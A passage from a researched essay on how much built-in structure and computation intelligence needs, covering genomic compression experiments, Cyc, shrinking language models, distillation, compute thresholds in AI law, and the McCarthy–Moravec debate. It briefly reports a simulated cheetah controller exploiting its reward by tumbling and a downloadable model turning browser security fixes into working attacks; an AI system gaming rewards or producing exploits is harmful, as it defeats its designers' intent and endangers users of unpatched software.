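Zador argues that compact inborn rules give animals much of what machine learning systems have to learn from data. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still grow up to dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from her.

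Evolution favours innate abilities because learning takes time, and young animals often die before they have finished. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, and a competitor starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If they end up equally good, the first species will outcompete the second, since more of its young survive the month. Learning is worth the delay when the world changes too fast for the genome to adapt. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

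Zador acknowledges that people depend on learning more than perhaps any other animal, but they too have a head start. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and then learn which face belongs to whom. A network with random parameters has no such head start, so Zador suggests that its training on labelled examples, usually called supervised learning, could as accurately be called "supervised evolution". On this view, language models train on far more text than a child encounters partly because they start without the innate structure that a genome provides.

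Zador also claims that only a machine structured like a brain can match human abilities, because what people call general intelligence is really a set of specialised skills. This claim has held up less well. In 2019 he wrote that neural networks did not approach a four-year-old in language or common sense. Language models have since far surpassed that level, although their designers build in almost nothing about language. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT can train a copy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about 600 lines of code. It relies on large software libraries for the arithmetic, much as a genome relies on chemistry, but those libraries contain no grammar or facts. So a machine with enough data can do without most of the inborn structure, at least for work with text. This is much weaker evidence about the physical skills Zador emphasised, such as building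 a nest or stalking prey.

### Growing a network from a small set of rules

Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues later tested whether a compact set of rules could produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They gave every neuron in an ordinary network a label made of 0s and 1s. A second, much smaller network acted as the genome. It took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produced the whole large network.

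To find a good genome, they trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They used the small network to regenerate the large one, trained that a little more, and repeated the cycle. For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters, and the small ones had 1,973 or 613. Random guessing would score 10 per cent on each task in the table.

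| Task | Compression | Score before any learning | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated connection strengths in the digit network reduced its score to chance, so their arrangement mattered, not just their overall range. A network with 3.3 million parameters that played the video game BeamRider performed almost as well after being compressed about 3,500-fold.

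The researchers got much less compression, 4.9-fold, in their main test, in which a simulated cheetah had to run forwards. Ordinary training often produced a cheetah that tumbled on its head or slid along on its back, because these movements earned as much reward as running. Cheetahs controlled by networks grown from the small genome ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. The small genome may be unable to encode some of the odder solutions.

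Zador had hoped that a bottleneck would also make learning faster, but the results were mixed. The photograph networks started ahead but improved no faster than networks with random parameters. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. But one trained on photographs helped with house numbers, and transferring it worked as well as transferring the full network, even though the genome had 92 times fewer parameters.

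The highest of these compression ratios is still far below the 600,000-fold gap between the human genome and a list of the brain's connections. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might compress much further, but they tested it only on fairly small ones. They also used gradient descent, which calculates the direction in which to adjust each parameter, information that evolution lacks. *Complex computation from developmental priors*, which deals with the same problem, says that artificial evolution has not yet yielded a systematic way to discover powerful designs.

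Finding the compact rules also took more training than learning the task directly. The digit experiment ran for 500 rounds of 10,000 images, or 5 million presentations, while an ordinary network needed about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million. For an animal species the extra work is worthwhile, because every later generation inherits the result and has no other way to pass on its wiring. A company can copy all the parameters of a trained network, so it has no need to compress them into such rules unless doing so makes the network better at new tasks.

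### Writing common sense by hand

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Commercial AI was then largely expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, complained that such programs were brittle, failing on problems their builders had not foreseen, and took too much labour to build. Lenat thought they lacked the everyday knowledge that people fall back on. He expected that a machine with enough of this knowledge would learn the rest by reading.

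Lenat's forecasts were much too optimistic. He and his colleagues planned to build the knowledge base in a decade. Five years in, Lenat and Guha argued in *CYC* (1990) that the project might be finished in another five. It was still unfinished in 2023, when Lenat and Marcus reported tens of millions of handwritten assertions and 2,000 person-years of work in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. Yuxi Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc*, gives 30 million rules and $200 million, or about $7 a rule. Turing's sixty programmers would have put in 3,000 person-years, so Cyc is probably the closest anyone has come to trying the slow method Turing wanted to avoid.

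Cyc's staff found missing knowledge by reading ordinary text and asking what the writer had taken for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know at once that the head belongs to the horse. To record why, the staff had to enter that horses have heads and barns don't. They then generalised each statement as far as they could, from horses to animals, while allowing for exceptions such as the many-headed hydra.

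Cyc's staff saved a vast amount of typing by writing general rules. Recording separately that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would have taken on the order of 100 million rules. The staff instead loaded the biologists' classification of species and added one default rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. Lenat and Marcus say that shortcuts of this kind cut the work from a trillion person-hours to a few million. Like the wiring rules in a genome, these shortcuts are short but can regenerate a list far too long to store.

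Cyc could reason with its statements and show each step. Lenat and Marcus give the example of working out whether a person is smiling as they watch their daughter take her first step. Cyc has rules saying that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling, derives a contradiction, and concludes that they probably are. The conclusion is only probable because each rule has exceptions, and a longer argument is more likely to run into one. If each of ten steps holds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument holds about 60 per cent of the time.

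Cyc also needed specialised programs to use its knowledge quickly. Its language could express nearly anything people say, but general methods for drawing conclusions from statements in such a language are extremely slow. Its developers wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, one of which only solves quadratic equations. They kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, but turned it off after Lenat noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. With the specialised programs, Cyc could answer many questions almost instantly on a laptop.

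Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that was meant to find suitable patients for clinical studies and explain its choices. But Cyc never reached the stage of teaching itself by reading, and Liu finds no evidence that it had general intelligence. Its abilities are hard to judge from outside because Cycorp, the company that ran the project, was secretive and did not enter it in public benchmarks.

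### Learning common sense from text

Language models acquired much of the same knowledge without anyone entering it as rules. When Lenat and Marcus compared the two approaches in 2023, they found that ChatGPT still made errors no person would make. It wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Current models answer questions like this easily. Lenat and Marcus also complained that a model can't reliably explain where its answers come from. That criticism has held up better, and it was their main reason for wanting to combine the two kinds of system.

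The success of language models does not show that Lenat overestimated how much a machine has to know. Thirty million assertions at a generous 100 bits each come to 3 × 10^9 bits, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 could hold. Much of what a model stores is trivia, so common sense might take up only a small part of that capacity, but nobody has separated the two. The BabyLM models also did poorly on everyday knowledge, which suggests that present methods need a lot of text to learn common sense.

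Cyc's failure doesn't show how much knowledge has to be built in either. It may have failed because thirty million rules were too few, or because the rules, though sufficient in number, were written in logic, which made them slow for a machine to use and hard for it to add to by itself.

Lenat's clearest mistake was to think that people had to write knowledge down specially for the machine before it could start to learn from ordinary text. In a sense, people had already done most of that work by writing for other reasons, so developers could use the text cheaply. Qwen3's training text contained about 2.7 × 10^13 words. If people wrote all of it at 1,000 words an hour, working 2,000 hours a year, it took them more than 13 million person-years, several thousand times the effort that went into Cyc. The true figure is lower because models wrote some of the text.

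A network that starts with random parameters can therefore learn common sense with almost nothing built in, if it gets far more text than any child does. A machine that learns from as little data as a child does would need more built in. Judging by the size of the genome, that extra design could fit into tens or hundreds of megabytes, but nobody knows how to write it. As a cruder substitute, developers can start each new task from an already trained model. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about 450 times as much as the human genome.

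## How small a capable system can be

Current models can do far more than GPT-3 with far fewer parameters. Some people think a general intelligence could be many orders of magnitude smaller still.

### A 286 and a home computer from 1995

Yudkowsky has given the lowest estimates. In a conversation quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he said that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, perhaps with less fine control of movement. He expected human programmers to need a more powerful machine, but wouldn't be surprised if their limit was a home computer from 1995, which might take them a hundred or a thousand years to approach. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either estimate.

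A machine that watches sharp live video needs a faster processor than a 286, because it has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second has 9.2 million pixels a second, while a 286 running at 12 megahertz could carry out at most about 6 million of its simplest instructions a second. But coarse video of 100 by 100 pixels at 10 frames a second has only 100,000 pixels a second, and a machine that works with text needs no video at all.

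Byrnes also objects that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. His hunch is that this is too little to hold the knowledge needed for human-level work in a world as complicated as ours, and he thinks the chip is too slow to work out on demand whatever it can't store. Sixteen megabytes is about 1.3 × 10^8 bits, ten times what Mollica and Piantadosi estimate for knowing English but only about an eighth of what Landauer thought an adult remembers. A hard disk could hold the rest, though reading from it would slow the chip down. Much of what an adult remembers is also useless for any given job, so the objection makes the claim unlikely without ruling it out.

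The 1995 computer has a similar problem with speed. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests that Yudkowsky may have meant something like a 90-megahertz Pentium, which could do at most about 10^8 FLOP/s. Byrnes's lowest estimate for a human-level system is 10^11 FLOP/s, so Yudkowsky would need a method that uses a thousandth of that computation.

The same essay tries to find a computer that is certainly too small. Its safest candidate is the Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. A plain list of 10,000 English words takes up 76 kilobytes, so the machine couldn't hold an adult's vocabulary without compression, let alone the meanings. The essay then suggests that 512 kilobytes would also be too little for fluent language. If a program describes each word with 100 numbers of one byte each, only about 5,000 words fit. But a cleverer program might store words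 differently. Mollica and Piantadosi's lowest estimates for English come to about a million bits, a quarter of the 512 kilobytes.

For larger machines, the essay has to rely on history. The Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1975, had 8 megabytes of memory and did 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s. Programmers have had that much computing power on their desks since the late 1990s without producing a general intelligence, and evolution has not produced one in the fruit fly, whose brain is roughly comparable. This is good evidence that nobody will build one on such a machine by accident, but only weak evidence about the smallest machine that could run one, because Yudkowsky expects the search for the right program to take centuries.

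### Chess and puzzles

Chess is the best-known case of a task that turned out to need a much smaller system than people thought. Christiano said in 2018 that a brain very much smaller than an insect's would be enough to play much better than any person, though players feel that the game takes all their intelligence. Byrnes checked this roughly and thinks a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play superhuman chess, while a honey bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses.

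Parameter counts understate the computation that chess takes, because programs of this type may run the network on tens of thousands of positions a second. A better example is Pocket Fritz 4, an older kind of program, which won a 2009 tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while running on a mobile phone. Its performance rating of 2898 was higher than any person's rating at the time, although ten games are a small sample. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second on a 528-megahertz chip. A bee's brain handles a billion events a second if each synapse receives one spike a second, so by this count the phone did no more work than the bee's brain.

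Chess shows that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Human brains did not evolve to play chess and are very inefficient at it. They did not evolve to do science either, and Christiano thinks it conceivable that a brain no smarter than a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, would far outperform people at both. A crow has one or two billion neurons, so scaling down Carlsmith's figure for the human brain by neuron count gives somewhat more than 10^13 FLOP/s for a crow's brain.

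But chess programs are unusually easy to shrink. The board has 64 squares, the rules never change, and a program can work out the result of any move without knowing anything about the world. A chemist planning an experiment has no exact rules to search through and needs to know a great deal of chemistry. Christiano accepts that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but says it isn't clear how much better. Pocket Fritz also needed less computation because it only played chess. Nobody knows of a comparable way to reduce computation for a system that has to handle problems its designers did not foresee.

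The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described in *Less is More* (2025), solves puzzles with about 7 million parameters in only two layers. It relies on applying those layers repeatedly. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates a set of working numbers and then revises its proposed answer. In her tests it solved about 45 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's test, and 8 per cent of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vastly larger model, had scored 37 and 5 per cent.

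These results are remarkable for such a small network, but the comparison with Gemini is uneven. Gemini had to solve each puzzle from its worked examples alone. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained her network on the worked examples from the test puzzles, including up to 1,000 altered versions of each, with colours swapped and grids rotated. The network also received a label identifying each puzzle, and Roye-Azar and colleagues (2025) found that it solved nothing when they replaced the label with a blank or random one. It therefore needs more training to solve a new puzzle, whereas a person or a language model needs only to look at the examples.

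Training took about three days on four H100 chips, or up to 10^21 FLOP, which is a three-hundredth of what GPT-3 used. The network has 25,000 times fewer parameters than GPT-3 and can't read a sentence. The result shows that repeated computation can replace a great many parameters on puzzles with a fixed format, but not that a general reasoner could fit in 7 million parameters.

### What fits on one graphics card

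Language models are a less extreme example but much better evidence, because a single small model can write software, answer science questions and summarise a contract. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for a model that fits on one gaming graphics card to match the performance of the best model of any size.

Epoch first calculated how large a model fits on a graphics card. A model compressed to about 4 bits per parameter takes up roughly 0.54 bytes for each. The card also needs about 7 gigabytes for the record of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 more for other software. That leaves room for about 27 billion parameters on Byrnes's 24-gigabyte card, and about 40 billion on its successor, the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes and cost under $2,500. Models that reason at length need more room for the record. At 20,000 tokens, the newer card has room for only about 25 billion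 parameters.

The average delay depended on the measure:

| Measure | Delay in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena, in which people choose between two models' answers | 12.4 |

The only measure based on people's preferences gives the longest delay. This fits Epoch's warning that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in ordinary use may be longer. For example, in Epoch's data, Hunyuan 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, one point more than the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it scored 52 on MMLU-Pro, compared with Claude's 77.

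Small models have continued to improve. In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that scored 52 on the Intelligence Index. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that this was one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. In a 2026 talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman had forecast that ability like GLM-5.2's would fit on one RTX 5090 in late 2027. He called this forecast conservative, and by the index he was right, because Qwen3.8 27B nearly matched GLM-5.2 more than a year before that date.

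Qwen, Alibaba's model team, also compared its new small model with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of early 2026. The small model scored 62 to Claude's 53 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. But Claude's score was the official one, while Qwen ran the other models on a version of the test in which it had corrected faulty tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the small model scored 31 and Claude 40.

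Small models fall behind most clearly on tests that depend on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that by April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 appeared, Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning on the Intelligence Index. On a separate test of factual recall, which subtracts points for wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. A 397-billion-parameter model from the same family as Qwen3.5 27B scored −30. More reasoning can't recover a fact that a model never stored, and at 2 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model can store less than 7 gigabytes. A person may not know much more than that, and people and models can both look things up, so the missing facts may not matter much for human-level work.

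Small models also make up for their size by computing for longer. On a newer and harder version of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* scores the model at 20, or 10 with its reasoning switched off. Inkling 2 Mini, a November model that reuses its layers much as the Tiny Recursive Model does, also scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis. A typical task took Qwen3.8 27B almost half an hour at 64 tokens a second, or about 110,000 tokens. At two FLOP per parameter per token, it needs only 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s while it writes, a third of the low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain. It can't do everything a person can, but it does a good deal of skilled work with that much computation.

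By late November 2026, Nanbeige4.3-33B led the small open models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* with 306 points on a different scale, just ahead of Qwen3.8 27B at 303. K2 Horizon, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 263, higher than the 254 of Google's Gemma 4 31B, which had been one of the two best small models in April. At 4 bits per parameter, K2 Horizon would take up less than 4 gigabytes.

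Better hardware doesn't explain the improvement. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the largest MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the best model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Intelligence Index. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months. Test scores can't support that claim, because a model that scores 20 isn't necessarily twice as intelligent as one that scores 10, but the improvement on a fixed amount of memory is still real.

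### Learning from a larger model

Small models catch up so quickly partly because they can learn from large ones. Developers call this distillation, and they call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained students to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher gave to every possible answer. In ordinary training, a model that reads "She poured the tea into the" learns only that the writer's next word was "cup". A teacher might give "cup" 60 per cent, "pot" 15 and "mug" 10, so the student also learns which other words would have made sense.

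If developers can't see the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student on text the teacher writes, including its reasoning. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 on GPQA Diamond, and the Qwen model of the same size trained on R1's examples scored 62.

DeepSeek also tried to produce the same improvement without a teacher, by having a Qwen model of that size practise on problems with checkable answers. After long practice it solved 47 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest, while the student trained on R1's examples solved 73 per cent. Practice had worked very well for the large model, but the small one improved more by copying the large model's reasoning than by practising.

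A pretrained model can learn to reason well from very few examples of another model's reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, and the resulting model scored about 60 on GPQA Diamond. Using R1's reasoning for the same questions instead raised the score to 64. A thousand examples can't contain much science, so the training presumably taught the model to make better use of what it had already learned.

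The computation used to train a small model can therefore be a misleading measure of what its ability required. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) found that distillation saves computation only if the teacher already exists or will have several students. Training a single student directly is better if its teacher would also have to be trained. When a small model trained with little computation does surprisingly well, part of its ability often comes from an earlier and much larger training run.

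Small models can also improve without a teacher. Two months after DeepSeek's students appeared, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which it had improved mainly through reinforcement learning, though text from other models may have helped at the start. In Epoch's data, QwQ-32B scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 41 for R1's student of the same size. Nobody has measured how good the best small models would be without any contribution from larger ones. If small models need larger teachers, they can follow the best systems but will probably not overtake them, and the first human-level system would have to be large even if its successors were small.

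### How fast the requirement falls

Ho and colleagues based their estimate of about 3 times a year on more than 200 results from language models published from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error on a standard text from its number of parameters, amount of training data and year. If a newer model predicts the text better than an older one of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, they attribute the difference to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computation needed halves about every 8 months, but their range is 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

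Predicting text is only loosely related to doing useful work, so later estimates use benchmarks. The difficulty is that models soon reach 100 per cent on an easy test and start near zero on a hard one, so no single test can cover many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and tests on one scale, much as examiners do when different pupils have sat different papers. A model of ability C should score

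1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a test of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Since many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can find the values of C, D and a that fit all the scores best.

Epoch AI combined these abilities with the amount of computation used to train each model, and estimated in December 2025 that the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a factor of 1 (no progress) to a factor of 50. In the same month, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reported that development cost falls threefold a year.

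MIRI's figure of 16 to 60 times a year measures something narrower, called catch-up progress, which is how much less computation later models need to reach a level of ability that some model has already reached. The later developers know that the goal is possible, can often read how others did it, and may train on a stronger model's text. The models may also differ in how long they reason before answering, and a count of training FLOP leaves out that computation. The figure is useful for estimating when a known ability will take little computation to reach. It shouldn't be used to forecast when the best models will gain a new ability, because their developers can't learn from a model that already has it.

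Individual comparisons can give almost any rate of improvement. Epoch credits DeepSeek with training the best open model of its time on a tenth of the computation used for the next best, Meta's Llama 3. The largest Llama 3 model was only five months older, so the improvement would be 250-fold a year. Part of that difference must be because Meta had not used the best methods available. Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones, so a rate measured at one scale may not hold at another. Three to six times a year is a reasonable working range for improvement from methods alone, but the evidence does not exclude much faster progress.

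Users have seen prices fall at a similar or faster rate. Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for part of this. When they looked only at open models, which many companies can sell, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices, they found that better methods reduced prices by about a factor of three each year.

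Over the same period, running the leading models on these tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Suppose the best result on some test costs $100 this year. Next year the same result will cost $10 to $20, but the new best result will cost $300 to $1,800. The first human-level system may therefore be very expensive to run but become cheap soon afterwards. If an hour of its work cost $25,000, and the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it would reach the $25 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for a human-equivalent hour in three to four and a half years.

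### What this means for legal limits

Falling requirements are a problem for laws that define dangerous AI by the computation used to train it. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need monitoring, as would any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

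How long would a limit of 10^24 FLOP keep an existing ability out of reach? Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. If the computation needed falls by a factor r each year, it reaches the limit after

log(500) ÷ log(r) years.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 9.8 |
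| 6-fold | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Somebody could legally train a model as capable as Grok 4 by about the beginning of 2029 at Epoch AI's sixfold rate, or in early 2027 at MIRI's fastest rate. A fixed limit would therefore delay such a model by a few years, and regulators would have to keep lowering it. They might get some warning if progress sped up, because in tests on simulated data, Epoch AI's method could detect a doubling of the rate within two or three months.

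The projection probably overstates how fast a limit would fail under MIRI's treaty, which would also restrict research into more efficient training. Developers find better methods by running experiments, and media reports cited by Epoch AI suggest that OpenAI used most of its computing power for experiments in 2024. Progress would slow with less computation and no new large models to learn from. Today's small models also take more computation to train than their size suggests. Qwen2.5 32B fits on one RTX 5090, but training it on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the treaty would allow.

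Limits on training do much less to control models that people already have. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. In computer security the gap is six or seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. Improving such a model can also take very little computation. The 26 minutes of training in *s1* used a four-thousandth of the computation the treaty would allow for an existing model.

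The limit on chips is harder to get around. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would need five years to do 10^24 FLOP, but less than four months to do the 6 × 10^22 FLOP that Byrnes's figures imply for a machine that learned as efficiently as a person. If somebody found a learning method that efficient, a group too small for the treaty to monitor could train a human-level system, although doing so without monitoring would break the rules. On Byrnes's estimate, anyone who obtained the trained system could probably run it on a single gaming graphics card.

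A limit that prevented this would have to cover ordinary computers. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* proposes ending the production of powerful chips, removing existing ones, and probably keeping desktop computers well below the power of a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card. Because people can connect many small computers, the limit for a single machine would also have to be at least a thousand times lower than the level considered dangerous. According to the essay, removing existing machines would be hard and might create a black market. Removal would also take away computers that people use for almost everything else. How much protection this gave would depend on the minimum computing power a capable system needs, which nobody knows.

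## Whether hardware or programming has held AI back

Turing called the problem of building intelligent machines "mainly one of programming", and McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought so more than half a century later. In his opinion, the computers of the 1970s were already "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He argued that programs had plenty of speed and memory, but designers could give them only the intellectual mechanisms they understood. He thought human-level AI needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive.

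McCarthy argued that if a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as people, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. Chess programs of the time played at grandmaster level by examining huge numbers of positions, and Go programs still played badly. He thought Go players divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how the parts interact, whereas programs treated the position as a whole. He also complained that computer chess had become a competition, and compared this to geneticists spending their time breeding fruit flies to race.

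Hans Moravec, who had been McCarthy's student at Stanford, came to the opposite view while trying to give a robot stereoscopic vision in the early 1970s. The laboratory's computer was far too slow to do even that in real time. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy's position was the orthodoxy, and that McCarthy joked that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" rather than faster machines. In 1974, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 operations per second. The laboratory's computer ran at about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), so he wanted machines a million times as fast.

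In his reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought a good enough program could achieve it on existing computers. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in processing power. The two therefore disagreed less than their main claims suggest, since McCarthy was mostly talking about the least computation that would be enough, and Moravec about the computation researchers would need to get there.

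McCarthy's best objection was that a slow computer can run any program slowly. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. If so, by Moravec's own figures, the laboratory's computer should have been able to fully process one large picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time without demonstrating this.

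The objection works well against programs that people write by hand, but less well against programs that have to learn. EfficientNet-B2, the photograph-sorting network, needs about 10^9 operations per picture. A researcher in 1976 with a computer doing a million operations a second could have used the trained network to sort a picture in about 17 minutes, if the computer had enough memory. Training takes about three times as much computation per picture, so a single pass through the usual 1.3 million training pictures would have taken about 120 years, and the network needs many passes.

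### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec thought a shortage of computing power explained why AI had progressed so slowly. According to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets fell as fast as prices. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, his summary of a chapter on the subject, says that AI researchers had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million ones in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read printed text, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country.

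Chess was the main exception to the freeze, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs played very badly in the 1950s but improved steadily, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec attributes the improvement partly to a few good ideas and a growing store of known openings and endings, but mostly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

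The economist Robin Hanson wasn't convinced that computing power was what held AI back. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they expected those fields to need a lot of computing power, and had chosen problems where they thought the shortage was of knowledge. Progress in the fields they avoided could follow the speed of computers without being evidence of what held back the fields they chose. Moravec replied that most human ability is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He granted that other shortages would appear if someone gave a few researchers vast computing power overnight, but in the circumstances of 1998 he considered computer power "the pacing factor for AI".

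Hanson's point was a good one at the time. Speech recognition also improved for reasons besides faster computers. The Sphinx II program of 1992 learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. But later events favoured Moravec. Common sense was the standard example of a problem limited by knowledge, and language models made much more progress on it than Cyc's handwritten rules did. The models got the knowledge from text by using a great deal of computation.

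### Sutton's lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argues from this history that methods able to use more and more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. Researchers keep building in knowledge because it helps at first. The available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a somewhat longer period, computing becomes far cheaper and the built-in knowledge often gets in the way.

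He gives four examples. Programs that relied on deep search won at chess, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves won at Go. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later used still less built-in knowledge and more computation. In vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

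Go is evidence against McCarthy's view, since nobody had to program in the analysis of separate parts of the board. Chess supports him better. He predicted that programs would eventually play as well with far less computation, and in 2009 the phone program Pocket Fritz 4 examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Better methods made up the difference, but they came after faster machines had already beaten the best human player.

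Sutton also leaves much for programmers to do. Someone had to invent learning by self-play, and he acknowledges that vision networks still have convolution built in. He recommends designing methods that can discover things rather than writing down what people have already discovered, which is close to Turing's plan for a child machine. His examples don't show how much computation a good enough method would need, because they compare only methods known at the time.

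### A network from 1989, trained again

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had described in 1989, to try to measure how much a lack of methods, data and computing power had limited the original. The 1989 network was one of the first trained from start to finish on a practical task, reading handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small greyscale images. Training took three days on a workstation of the time and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images no longer seem to exist, so he made substitutes by shrinking images from a larger collection of digits.

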